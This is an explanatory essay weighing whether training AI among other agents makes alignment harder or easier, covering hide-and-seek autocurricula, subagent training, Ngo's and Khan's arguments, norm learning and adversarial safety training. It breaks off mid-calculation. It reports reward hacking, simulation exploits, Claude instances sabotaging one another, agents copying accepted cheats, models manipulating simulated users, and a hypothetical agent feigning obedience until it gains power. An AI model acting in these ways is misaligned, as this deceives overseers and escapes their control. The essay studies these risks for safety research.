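# Does training AI among other agents make it easier or harder to align?

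## What it means to train an AI among other agents

Developers can train an AI system alone, on a fixed set of tasks, or among other agents that compete with it, work with it or send it messages. An agent is any system that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a character in a simulated game or a language model that runs programs and browses the web. Social training is any training in which a system's reward depends on what other agents do. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system honestly does what its developers and users intend and remains open to correction. Some researchers expect social training to make alignment harder, some expect it to help, and others think the choice of reward matters much more than whether other agents are present.

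Most of this training uses reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and reward. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. It picks actions using a rule called its policy, which in modern systems is a neural network. The training algorithm adjusts the network so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. The aim is a high total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less. The designers write the reward but don't show the agent how to behave, so the algorithm has to search for behaviour that collects it. Sometimes it finds behaviour that earns the reward in a way the designers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking.

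### Several learners in one environment

The standard mathematical description of several agents in one environment is the Markov game. It has a set of states, and in each state all the agents choose one action each at the same time. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and everyone's actions. Each agent has its own reward function, which may depend on the other agents' actions as well as its own.

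That dependence changes the nature of the problem, and for two agents the reason fits in one line. Write π₂(a₂ | s) for the probability that agent 2 takes action a₂ in state s, and P for the transition rule. Agent 1 then faces an environment in which

P₁(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) · P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂),

where the sum runs over agent 2's possible actions. The left side is the chance that agent 1's action a₁ leads from state s to state s′, and agent 2's policy sits inside it. As long as agent 2 never changes, agent 1 has an ordinary single-agent problem with agent 2 as part of the scenery. Once agent 2 starts to learn, π₂ shifts, and agent 1's problem shifts with it, although nobody has touched the environment or the reward. In general, then, an agent in a Markov game has no best policy full stop. It has a best policy against these particular others, for as long as they stay as they are.

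These games fall into three classes, depending on how the agents' reward functions relate to one another. In a zero-sum game, such as chess, whatever one side gains the other loses. In a common-payoff game, all agents receive the same reward. Anything in between is a mixed-motive game, where interests are partly shared and partly opposed, as in trade, road traffic and most office work. The best-known mixed-motive game is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The table gives the first player's payoff, then the second's.

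| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, a player scores 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other defects, a player scores 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Each player therefore gains by defecting whatever the other does, but if both defect, they score 1 each instead of the 3 each they would have scored by cooperating. A social dilemma is a game like this one, in which every agent gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect.

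When the game is repeated, the better strategy can depend on the other player's policy. Suppose the game runs for ten rounds against a player that cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move. Constant cooperation earns 30 points, while constant defection earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. Under the same rules and payoffs, constant cooperation earns nothing against a player that always defects, and constant defection earns 10. A learning algorithm that always finds the better of these two strategies will therefore produce a cooperator with the first partner and a defector with the second, so a developer needs to know which other agents are present in training to predict the result.

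### Self-play and the hide-and-seek experiment

The simplest way to supply other agents is self-play, in which a system trains against or alongside current or past copies of itself. Self-play produced superhuman programs for backgammon and Go. It is useful because the opponent is always about as good as the learner, so the task gets harder as the learner improves. Researchers call the sequence of challenges that agents create for one another by improving an autocurriculum.

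*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) gave the clearest demonstration of an autocurriculum. The OpenAI team put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated arena with randomly placed walls and rooms, three to nine movable boxes and two movable ramps. The agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. Each game lasted 240 time steps. For the first 40%, the seekers could not move and nobody earned a reward, which gave the hiders time to prepare. After that, the hiders received +1 at each step if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. The game was therefore common-payoff within each team, while the two teams' interests were directly opposed. The only other reward term was a penalty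 for straying too far outside the play area, so agents earned nothing for moving boxes or using ramps.

At first the seekers chased and the hiders ran. After about 25 million games, the hiders had learned to build a fort by dragging boxes together or against walls and locking them in place. After another 75 million games, the seekers had learned to push a ramp up to the fort and jump in. Only 10 million games later, the hiders were using the preparation time to move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there. Baker and colleagues had expected no new strategies after this, but by 380 million games the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the fort. They could do this because the simulation let agents push themselves along even when they weren't on the ground. The hiders then learned to lock every box before they built anything.

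So the agents learned to use tools even though their designers never rewarded tool use. Each new strategy gave the other team a new problem to solve, so the designers didn't have to write a series of lessons by hand. This matters for alignment because behaviour that nobody specified may be welcome or unwelcome. Riding on boxes exploited a flaw in the simulation, and Baker and colleagues list it with other exploits, such as hiders fleeing the arena behind a shield of boxes. Systems trained alone also exploit flaws, but competition adds constant pressure to find new ones.

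The experiment also showed that multi-agent training can be hard to monitor. In single-agent training, a rising reward usually means the agent is getting better at the task. When two teams improve against each other, the reward can stay flat or fall while both are learning fast. The hiders' reward, for example, kept falling after they had discovered how to stop the box-riders. Baker and colleagues conclude that reward is an insufficient measure of progress in multi-agent settings. They tracked how far boxes and ramps moved instead, which works only if researchers already know what to look for.

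The hide-and-seek results have limited generality. Fewer of the six stages appeared when the arenas were less varied, and the researchers doubted that their environment had a seventh. Social training also gave only a modest benefit on other tasks, even in the same simulated world. The researchers retrained the agents on five new tasks, such as returning to a starting point or placing boxes on marked sites. On three tasks, the hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both agents starting from scratch and agents that had practised alone with a reward for reaching unfamiliar states, but on the other two they did not.

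### How language models meet other agents

The hide-and-seek agents knew nothing at the start, whereas a language model begins social training after it has been trained to predict enormous amounts of human writing and has learned a great deal about how people cooperate, bargain and lie. *How Kimi, Cursor, and Chroma Train Agentic Models with RL* (Schmid, 2026) compares three companies' accounts of the reinforcement learning that comes next, and all three started from a strong existing model. One, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, used reinforcement learning to teach its Kimi K2.5 model to split a task among subagents, which are other model instances that each do part of the work. This is subagent training, meaning reinforcement learning in which a model either delegates work to other instances or is one of the instances given work.

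The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) found only one company, Moonshot, that had publicly described using reinforcement learning to train an orchestrator, the model that assigns work to subagents. According to the survey, Moonshot's orchestrator can direct up to 100 subagents and learns when to create one in the same way that it learns any other action. The training signal also penalises it for parallel work that pads the record without bringing the task closer to completion. Moonshot's account leaves out too much for outsiders to repeat the training.

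In August 2026, OpenAI stated that it trains its frontier models to communicate with one another through a collaboration tool, and that in these settings a model can decide to launch a few subagents and delegate tasks to them. The statement appears in OpenAI's technical report on a break-in by its own agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company's investigation linked the agents' unsanctioned messages to this training. The finished product works similarly. *Multi-agent*, OpenAI's guide for software developers, describes a root agent that can create a tree of subagents, exchange messages with them, wait for their results and write the final answer.

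The main motive for training an AI among other agents is speed. In a podcast interview with Patel (2026), the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown explained that models do better the longer they think, but that nobody wants to wait three years for a reply. Many agents thinking in parallel reach an answer sooner. Brown conceded that they are less efficient than one long-running agent because no single agent has the whole problem in view, so good delegation is a skill worth training.

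Hugging Face's *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026), a tutorial for hobbyists and researchers, shows how to train a small team of agents for about $50 of computing. According to a summary in the Japanese news site oaoage's *TRL* (2026), four agents run on one shared small model. Each holds some whole numbers between 1 and 99, and the team succeeds if the agents exchange their numbers and one of them submits the complete list in the right order. The team is rewarded for success, minus a penalty for every token, or fragment of text, that the agents write. This taught the agents to communicate, and to do so briefly. Over 75 rounds of updates, the success rate rose from 6.6% to 82.3%, while the amount of text per team fell from about 13,000 tokens to about 8,000.

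All these cases are cooperative, which limits what we can learn about them from hide-and-seek. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 blog post, Will Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, distinguishes fully cooperative training from training that rewards each agent by its share of the credit and from outright competition. He notes that public information shows only subagent training, and he expects more complex kinds to follow as laboratories prepare models for larger jobs. Training still counts as social, but only mildly, if the orchestrator learns while its subagents stay fixed. The moving target of the Markov game then disappears, and the orchestrator's training looks much like single-agent training with tools that return unusually large amounts of text.

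### Company in training and company at work

To find out how social training affects alignment, researchers would train one copy of a model among other agents and another copy alone. The amount of training, the difficulty of the tasks and the effort spent on safety should match as closely as possible. The researchers would then measure how often each copy does something its developers and users did not intend, deceives them or resists correction. Social training makes alignment harder if the socially trained copy does worse on these measures, or takes more work to do equally well. Examples of bad behaviour in socially trained systems are not enough to show this, because a copy trained alone might behave just as badly.

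Commercial training runs usually teach several behaviors at once. *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (Patel, 2026) describes the model OpenAI was training in May 2026 as learning both to collaborate with other agents and to keep trying at tasks that seem impossible. If such a model later works with other agents to get around a restriction, the cause could be the collaboration training, the persistence training, or both.

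How a group of models behaves after training is a separate question, though it is easy to confuse with the first. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) examines such groups. In one experiment, researchers gave three instances of the same Claude model access to a shared program and told each to rewrite it in a different programming language, without mentioning the others. The instances soon assumed that somebody was obstructing them on purpose, and began to disable one another's accounts and kill one another's processes. The conflict came from incompatible instructions in a shared workspace, and a model that had never encountered another agent in training might well have done the same.

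Both effects can appear in the same set of results. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with different models, 98% of the runs with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Since the situation was identical, the difference must have come from the models. But the models differ in many ways besides any practice they may have had with other agents, so the gap alone is not evidence for or against social training.

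The cleaner design tests both copies of the model twice, once alone and once in a group. A difference between the copies in the same setting is a training effect, and a difference between the settings for the same copy is a group effect. Hugging Face's experiment with a number-sorting team made part of this comparison for capability. An untrained team succeeded 37.5% of the time when it kept the best of eight attempts at each problem, while the trained team succeeded 82.3% of the time with a single attempt. Both teams had four members, so grouping cannot explain the gap. The figures don't show how well a model would have done if it had practiced the same amount on its own.

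Training can also build group effects into the model. If agents develop a habit while sharing a training environment, and the habit earns reward, the next update makes it more likely. The Claude instances that sabotaged one another were not learning from the episode, but they would have been if the winner's reward had gone into a training update.

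## The case that social training makes alignment harder

In *Multi-agent safety* (2020), Richard Ngo considers how machine learning could produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad cognitive skills instead of skill at one task. Training one would require a curriculum, meaning a sequence of tasks or environments that builds up such skills, and writing one by hand may be very hard. Programs that master Go or StarCraft don't seem to become generally intelligent. With an autocurriculum, nobody has to write the tasks, because agents in a rich simulated world keep setting one another new problems. Ngo takes the idea seriously because human intelligence evolved through competition and cooperation among people. His account of the goals such agents would develop is the main argument against social training.

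Ngo returned to the subject in *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* (2021). Two of the claims are that multi-agent training is one of the most dangerous ways to build AGI and that standard safety techniques won't work in it. Ngo thought all eight were worth investigating, but he did not believe that all of them were true as stated.

### Motives that rivalry rewards

Ngo gives the example of designers who fill a virtual world with agents and reward each one for the food it gathers. Because the agents compete for food, one can gain by working out the simulation's physics, inventing a way to communicate or forming a coalition. Presumably it can also gain by bluffing and hoarding. Ngo points out that people can be deceptive, manipulative and power-hungry, and he finds it plausible that many such traits developed because people competed with each other. He thinks an AGI would be safer,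 and less goal-directed, if its developers trained it only to answer questions or do other limited jobs.

Ngo worries most about motives that are useful in nearly every situation, such as gathering resources and building coalitions, because training would reinforce them repeatedly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already argued that an agent with almost any goal has reason to acquire resources as a means to that goal. Bostrom's argument starts with an agent that already has a goal, whereas Ngo describes how training could make an agent want resources in the first place.

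Models can also learn bad habits without competing against rivals. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned manipulation and deception. Ngo's contrast between dangerous competitors and safer question-answerers therefore looks too sharp, at least when the reward comes from people the model can fool.

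### Why the reward gives less control

Ngo expects researchers to choose rewards of little importance, such as virtual food, because they can't easily recognise and reward general cognitive skills directly. The reward only has to make agents compete and cooperate, and the interesting behaviour comes from those interactions. Changing the reward therefore gives designers little control over that behaviour. If they replaced the food with firewood, for example, the agents would still have reason to form coalitions.

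An obvious fix is to add a second reward term that penalises bad behaviour. Researchers have developed ways to help people judge the work of very capable systems, such as debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Ngo objects that researchers usually present these methods as ways to get a task done well, and a simulated society has no such task. For example, it is unclear whether an agent should lose reward for taking food from a neighbour, because the food is worthless to the designers and the raid may build the skills they want.

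Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) give a more general account of the same loss of control in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*. They discuss open-ended search, a family of methods meant to keep producing new things without a fixed end point. They distinguish between the outcome the designer wants (the ideal objective), the pressure the algorithm applies (the explicit incentives), and what the resulting agents come to pursue (the agent incentives). In ordinary machine learning the first two are close, because someone who wants an accurate classifier can reward accuracy. In open-ended search, the explicit incentives are often only a guess about which conditions will eventually lead to the desired outcome.

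In biological evolution, the ideal objective, the explicit incentive and the goals agents actually pursue can differ widely. Suppose the ideal objective were beneficial intelligence. The explicit incentive is survival and reproduction, but people pursue things like food and sex, and use birth control. Tierra, a program from the early 1990s in which pieces of code copied themselves inside a shared memory, is a much simpler case. The only goals were to survive and replicate. From one hand-written ancestor, the system produced parasites, and then parasites that preyed on the parasites. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer of such a system to the regulator of an economy, who sets the rules without choosing the products.

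They don't conclude that control is hopeless. People bred friendly dogs from wolves, and breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, so later selection can reshape what an open-ended process has made. Other interventions went badly. An attempt to increase honey production created "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage without solving the problem they were meant to solve. I think the foxes are the most useful example, because they count against the idea that old motives always survive a short period of new training. But an AGI might pretend to have the motives its trainers want, whereas a fox presumably can't pretend to be tame to get past its breeder.

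Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, add a formal statement of why testing such a system once is not enough. Let h(A) be the harm that a product A of the system would do, and let Mₜ be what an observer has learned by time t. The observer's estimate of the risk is

Rₜ(A) = E[h(A) | Mₜ],

and a product counts as acceptably safe if this is at most some threshold ε. Certification fails when, for some later times t′ < t\*,

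Rₜ(Aₜ′) ≤ ε but Rₜ(Aₜ\*) > ε.

In words, the product that appears at t′ passes, while a stranger one that appears at t\* does not. The formula describes a possibility, but it doesn't measure how often it happens. In a harmless example, someone who inspected the hide-and-seek agents after 100 million games would have seen them using ramps but not yet riding boxes.

### Late training and the obedient chief executive

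If agents came out of a simulated society with bad motives, Ngo worries that fine-tuning, or further training on particular tasks, would be too short to change their core motives, though a short stage would be easier to supervise closely. Ngo again reasons from human evolution to argue that fine-tuning would be short. Natural selection gave our ancestors abstraction, long-term memory and theory of mind, the ability to represent what someone else knows or wants. It selected for almost none of the tasks in a modern economy, yet people learn those in a few years. By analogy, an agent with general skills should need only a little fine-tuning to become useful.

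Ngo imagines an agent that learned to want resources because they were reliably useful earlier in training. Its developers now fine-tune it to be a chief executive, a job in which it must not hoard resources for itself. The agent could discard the old goal, or it could keep the goal and realise that the best way to achieve it is to feign obedience until it has more power. Either agent would look like a good chief executive during fine-tuning, so the reward does not distinguish between them. He thinks the second outcome is more likely because it takes only one additional inference, while the first requires training to remove a goal that it had reinforced for a very long time.

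The comparison is informal. Training algorithms don't measure the number of inferences, and nobody knows how much fine-tuning it takes to remove a motive of this kind. The agent would also have to understand that it was in training and that obeying now would serve its goals later. This assumption was quite speculative in 2020 but is less so today. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) describes current models that sometimes reason about how training will change them, mostly with well-meaning motives.

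Ngo's proposed remedy is to reward agents for obeying people during the long early stage. A commenter on the essay objected that agents might learn obedience, too, only as a means to resources or survival. The reply was that timing could make a large difference, because rewards for obedience might begin 20% of the way through training instead of 99%.

### Familiar safety problems among other learners

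Ngo's argument concerns how an agent gets its motives. In *Why multi-agent safety is important*, a partly adversarial collaboration with Robert Kirk, Akbir Khan argues that even an agent that starts with the right motives can be hard to keep aligned. The essay mostly concerns systems that keep learning after release. Khan compares such a system to a child who arrives at school with exactly its parents' values, which are much harder to keep intact in a class of thirty than in a class of one.

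Training AI among other agents makes it harder to test for robustness, meaning good behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Developers can search for inputs that make a system misbehave, but when other agents are present, they have to search over combinations of world states and those agents' behaviour. Some of those agents may be cleverer than any in training. Interpretability, the study of how a network reaches its decisions, also gets harder. Researchers usually start with a known output and ask why the network produced it. If agents can invent signals, researchers would first have to notice that a channel carries a new kind of message, then work out what it means.

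Khan also describes problems that a lone system doesn't have. In mixed-motive games, learning agents often settle into mutual defection and find it very hard to get out. A human supervisor may not know what to ask for, since the right behaviour for one agent depends on what the other agents do. Agents can also pick up bad habits from successful neighbours. In Khan's example, a nearly aligned system meets one that produces more energy while damaging the environment, takes it for an expert and copies it. If each then copies slightly worse behaviour from the other, both can drift a long way from what their developers wanted, even if nobody updates their networks.

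*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides good experimental evidence for this kind of copying. It reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. The agents rarely cheated when they worked alone, but 94% did so after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. Rejecting the cheat was weak protection, as 34% still cheated after seeing that an AI reviewer had turned it down. The cheating also carried over to a new problem with an empty record of teammates' work. There, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. These effects came from seeing teammates' work during a task, not from training, but training could make them lasting if the copied cheats earned reward.

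In *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, Manheim (2018) explains why the presence of other agents creates so many ways to fail. He builds on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once someone optimises for it. Every agent relies on a simplified model of its surroundings, including any other agents in them. Manheim lists five kinds of failure that can result.

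| Failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental steering | Agents jointly push a system to a point where their measures mislead them | Two pricing programs drove a biology book on Amazon to tens of millions of dollars |
| Coordination failure | Agents with compatible goals waste effort competing for resources | Scientists spend time on grant applications that they could spend on research |
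| Adversarial optimisation | An opponent exploits gaps in the victim's model | Traders provoke a price movement and profit from the reaction |
| Input spoofing and filtering | An opponent plants false evidence or hides true evidence | Sellers post false reviews in a rating system |
| Goal co-option | An opponent interferes directly with the victim's reward, data or output | Attackers change the labels on training examples |

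One of his models of accidental steering shows that the agents need no ill will at all. Agent i controls a quantity xᵢ and tries to make it large. They all share the goal

G = a + Σxᵢ if Σxᵢ ≤ T, and G = a − Σxᵢ if Σxᵢ > T,

where a is a constant and T is a threshold that no agent can see. With ten agents and T = 100, the goal stands at a + 100 when each agent chooses 10. If each chooses 11, every agent's own measure improves and the goal collapses to a − 110. Overfishing can work like this when each region watches only its own catch.

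Most of Manheim's examples come from systems already in use. His one remark about training is that self-play is especially likely to reinforce a system's errors, because the feedback comes from the same mistaken model that produced the behaviour. If both sides of a game share a false belief, neither is likely to discover it. Anderson concludes from recent incidents with deployed agents that a group doesn't necessarily inherit its members' safety properties, such as being open to correction, so testing each agent separately may miss problems in the group.

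### Honesty has a social history too

A commenter on *Eight claims* raised the main objection to Ngo's evolutionary premise. The commenter argued that honesty evolved through social life, as deception may have, so if competition among people explains why they lie, their dealings with each other should also help explain why they often tell the truth. This made the commenter lean towards optimism.

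Another commenter replied that honesty evolved where groups could penalize lying or give individuals ways to make binding commitments. A single system that learns in front of a fixed human audience faces no such group. Both commenters accepted that training among many agents might create pressure to be honest, so social training could produce honesty as well as deceit. The second commenter still thought deception would probably prevail by default.

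Social training might make AI systems honest with one another but leave them dishonest with people. One participant in the discussion quoted the biologist J. B. S. Haldane on a comparable case in evolution, a rare gene that makes its carrier jump into a river to save a child, at a one-in-ten risk of drowning. If the child is the carrier's brother or sister, it has an even chance of carrying the gene too, so ten rescues save five copies on average for each copy lost. For a nephew the ratio is two and a half to one, and for a first cousin the advantage is very slight. Selection of this kind favours altruism towards relatives but does little to favour it towards strangers.

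The nearest thing to kinship in machine learning is probably a shared reward. Agents that share a reward generally lose by misleading their teammates, but not necessarily by misleading the person who reads their report. Developers would have to penalize that deception too, and agents can exploit the enforcement system itself. In the experiments in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, misaligned agents used simple enforcement mechanisms to gain a competitive advantage.

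### The order of training has changed

Ngo's scenario puts a long period of multi-agent training first and real-world tasks last. Developers of language models now do roughly the reverse, training models first on human writing and only later, if at all, with other agents. In 2020, Ngo said that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was the existing system closest to his scenario, but its long early stage was text prediction rather than life in a simulated society. Open-ended research has moved in the same direction. Sheth and colleagues note that researchers now use language models to guide the search because the models have learned a good deal about human preferences.

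This most weakens the claim that good behaviour has no clear meaning during training. Users want agents to write software and divide up research questions, so developers can usually say what a good result looks like. Khan's narrower point still holds in mixed-motive tasks, such as a buyer's agent haggling with a seller's agent, where it is not obvious how hard an agent should push or whether it may bluff.

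The claim that rivalry forms an agent's first motives no longer fits either, because a language model's early tendencies come from human text, which contains plenty of deceit and ambition alongside honesty. If a long early stage outweighs a short late one, as Ngo reasons about fine-tuning, a brief later period among other agents should not change a model's basic motives much. That is mildly reassuring, but only if those motives were acceptable to begin with and the social stage stays short.

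The concern about losing control through the reward holds up much better because it doesn't depend on how the agents began, although it is weaker when only an orchestrator learns. Khoriaty and Riché (2026), in *Social Sanction Gaming gives Multi-Agent AIs Powerful Control over their Reinforcement*, argue that agents that help or hinder one another during training could also influence what the training reinforces. They call this argument conceptual and speculative.

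A model could still feign obedience in the new order, but this problem is not specific to social training. A model trained alone could also pick up an unwanted motive and hide it for the same reason as Ngo's chief executive. Ngo says that a complex environment with a single agent could create similar challenges. To show that social training is worse in this respect, critics would need evidence that it produces unwanted motives more often or makes them harder to remove.

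How strongly training selects for hoarding and manipulation depends on how much agents gain from each other's losses. In cooperative subagent training, an agent has little to gain by outwitting its teammates, so this part of Ngo's argument applies mainly to the more competitive kinds of training that Anderson expects to come later.

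## The case that social training makes alignment easier

In *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety*, Ngo also claims that multi-agent training makes important new safety techniques possible. His examples are methods for learning a group's norms, games in which a machine has to find out what a person wants, and environments that favour obedient agents. The computer scientist Natasha Jaques has since added an argument about ordinary chatbots, whose users change their behaviour in response to the model.

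### Learning what a group allows

Developers can't write a reward that covers every situation, just as an employer can't write a contract that does. Laws and customs fill the gaps in contracts. A salesman knows not to bribe an inspector even if his contract mentions only sales. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argue that an aligned AI system would have to fill the gaps in its reward in the same way. It would predict how the surrounding community would respond to an action and count likely disapproval against it, even though its designers never wrote that penalty into the reward. They regard this as a different research programme from learning one person's preferences, because a norm is a pattern in the behaviour of a group.

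Hadfield calls the skill normative competence. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, she, Rakshit Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell define it as the ability to detect social sanctions, attribute them to specific behaviour and adjust future actions. A sanction is any response that penalises behaviour, from mockery to exclusion. In one of their examples, an AI agent chooses suppliers for a large retailer by price, quality and reliability. A local politician urges it to drop a supplier who opposed his re-election. Another supplier, which has been delivering late, offers to file a false safety complaint against the retailer's competitor in return for a new contract. Price and quality don't settle either case, and a rule written in advance for these two cases probably wouldn't cover the next one.

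The essay describes a community by a classification that labels every action in every state as permissible or not, and a rule for how members respond to violations. A newcomer knows neither and has to update its beliefs from what it sees. It is ε-competent if, across the communities it might join, it performs within ε of an agent that knew the local rules from the start. Sometimes ε can't reach zero because the only way to discover a rule is to break it and be punished.

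Given this definition, the argument favours social training because a model can learn one community's rules from a document, but to do well in unfamiliar communities it has to learn how sanctions work in general. Practice in many different groups is an obvious way to learn that. Hadfield (2025) likewise argues in *Alignment is social* that static documents such as constitutions are not enough, because human societies' norms keep changing.

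Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached similar advice from a theory of human behaviour. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) holds that people are guided mostly by a sense of what suits a particular role, place and community. They usually do what someone like them does in a situation like this, completing a pattern much as a language model continues a text, rather than working out which action is most rewarding. A behaviour is a norm if a community customarily approves of it or disapproves of its opposite. Because a comedy writer's assistant and a kindergarten teacher's assistant need different standards, Leibo and colleagues would let each community shape its own copy of a model. The copy would learn from its users' approval and disapproval, and from watching people correct one another.

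They don't offer this as a route to alignment, a word they think suggests that people share a hidden goal a machine could discover. Real societies, they say, hold together through laws, courts and manners even though their members disagree about basic values. They also don't equate appropriate with good, since many societies once considered slavery appropriate. But developers and users usually want a model to behave appropriately, so the skill would cover much of alignment in the ordinary sense, though not refusing to go along with a bad custom.

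*A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) argues that agents stop learning when their surroundings stop changing, and that other agents keep supplying something new to learn from. That argument is about ability rather than safety, but another part of the paper bears on alignment. When the success of individual members depends on the success of their group, groups tend to develop ways of suppressing conflict, as a body does when it removes damaged cells. Human institutions do something similar with reputation, punishment and pay. But the paper also points out that intelligent members are harder for a group to control than simple ones. If so, group discipline may work worst on the systems that people most need to keep in check.

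Existing models are not very good at picking up norms. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) placed models in simulated cafés, shops and similar settings, each with a hidden and deliberately arbitrary rule, such as which door to leave by. A model had 200 steps to infer the rule from the other agents' behaviour and from the red cross that marked each violation. The best model then finished its task without a violation in 55.3% of tests. Models could sometimes correct themselves after being sanctioned, but they learned little from seeing others sanctioned, and training hardly improved that. But the other agents followed fixed scripts, so the result is only weak evidence about training among agents that also learn.

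*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) reports a different fault. Newcomers had to follow a group's unstated rule, such as including a certain symbol, before the group would share its answers. Newcomers that only remembered earlier rounds rarely learned the rule. Those with an extra component for inferring norms did better, but they also copied individual members' quirks, even when this used up a limited word allowance. Children also copy pointless actions, but they do it less when copying has a downside for them.

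So social training might fill a gap, though neither experiment shows that it would. Much of what a model knows about norms comes from other sources. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026), the newer version of the DeepMind theory, starts with actors that have already absorbed a culture from human writing, rather than blank learners learning from reward. On that picture, a language model doesn't need a simulated society to learn that bribery is wrong, but it might still need practice at noticing rules that nobody has written down.

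The most serious objection is that an agent learns the norms of whoever sanctions it. If only AI systems did the sanctioning, nothing would ensure that the norms protected people. Agents that punished a teammate for wasting the group's time might also punish one that stopped to ask a human for permission, and a normatively competent agent would soon learn not to ask.

Hadfield and Leibo avoid part of this problem because they want AI systems to learn from human communities. But people can also teach a system to behave badly. Leibo and colleagues give the example of Tay, a chatbot that some users deliberately taught to speak offensively, and they suggest that a system should not act on a newly learned norm until it has passed safety checks. People also give feedback much more slowly than a simulation can, so developers would be tempted to let AI systems fill most of the roles in the community.

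A second difficulty is that an agent can avoid sanctions without respecting norms. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay distinguishes competence from compliance, which means following the community's rules even when a violation would probably go unpunished. Its measure of compliance, sanction regret, counts an agent's excess violations whether or not anyone reacts to them. A competent agent could have high sanction regret if it broke rules only where nobody was looking. Training with sanctions rewards competence directly, but it rewards compliance only where other agents can observe violations.

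### Users who respond

In *LLM Safety is a Multi-agent Problem*, Jaques argues that a model's users are a moving target, like the other agents in a Markov game, because they adapt and look for their best response to the model. Safety training, on this view, wrongly treats them as a fixed part of the environment. Someone whose request fails will rephrase it, split it into harmless-looking pieces or share a trick that worked for somebody else. A model that has become safe against last month's prompts may therefore not be safe against the next ones.

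The usual remedy is red-teaming, in which testers or other models search for prompts that produce harmful answers. Jaques, in *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, objects that developers generally attack a fixed copy of the model, collect the successful prompts and train on them later. Since the target never changes, an attacker that learns by reward keeps repeating its best few exploits. Jaques proposes training the attacker and defender at the same time. Each time the defender learns to resist an attack, that attack stops earning reward and the attacker has to find another.

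The defender loses if it gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request, so it can't win by refusing everything. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing its own strategy alone. If every prompt has at least one acceptable reply, then at equilibrium the defender gives an acceptable reply to any prompt. To see why, suppose the attacker scores 0 for an acceptable reply and 1 for a bad one. A defender that always replied acceptably would hold the attacker to 0, so, because the game is zero-sum, the attacker can't score more than 0 at equilibrium. If any prompt would earn it more, the attacker would gain by switching to that prompt.

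The guarantee holds only if the game converges to the equilibrium, as Jaques herself says, and nothing ensures that two large neural networks will get there in a finite amount of training. It also depends on a separate model that judges which replies are harmful. "Safe" therefore means safe according to that judge, and a harmful reply that the judge misses counts as a success for the defender. In her experiments, the attacker was also the same model as the defender with different instructions, so it may have shared the defender's blind spots. The measured improvements were still large, and the method belongs with the other practical uses of multi-agent training.

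The argument is less complete for most users, who aren't attackers. Jaques also blames the neglect of adaptive users for the way language models distort people's writing. A person who gradually hands over more of her writing to a model is adapting too, but the guarantee doesn't apply to her because she and the model aren't in a zero-sum game. Training with simulated users isn't enough to make a model safe either. Williams and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate them. Being able to predict how people will change in response to it helps a model steer them as well as serve them.

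### A machine that does not know the goal

An assistance game is a game between a person and a machine in which both receive the same reward but only the person knows what it depends on. Researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley developed the idea. At each step of this Markov game, both players receive

R(s, a_H, a_M; θ),

where s is the state, a_H and a_M are the actions of the human and the machine, and θ describes what the human wants. The human knows θ. The machine starts with a probability for each possible θ and learns more by watching. When the human acts, it applies Bayes' rule:

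P(θ | a_H, s) ∝ P(a_H | s, θ) · P(θ).

In this common-payoff game, the human and the machine share the same reward, so their interests don't conflict. The human's behaviour is the machine's only evidence about that reward, which gives the machine a reason to ask questions, watch the human and accept correction.

The case for deference follows from a short calculation. Suppose the machine is considering an action that would be worth U to the human, and it doesn't know whether U is positive or negative. It can act at once, do nothing, or propose the action and let the human decide. Acting is worth E[U] on average and doing nothing is worth 0. If the human approves exactly those actions that would benefit her, letting her decide is worth E[max(U, 0)], and

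E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

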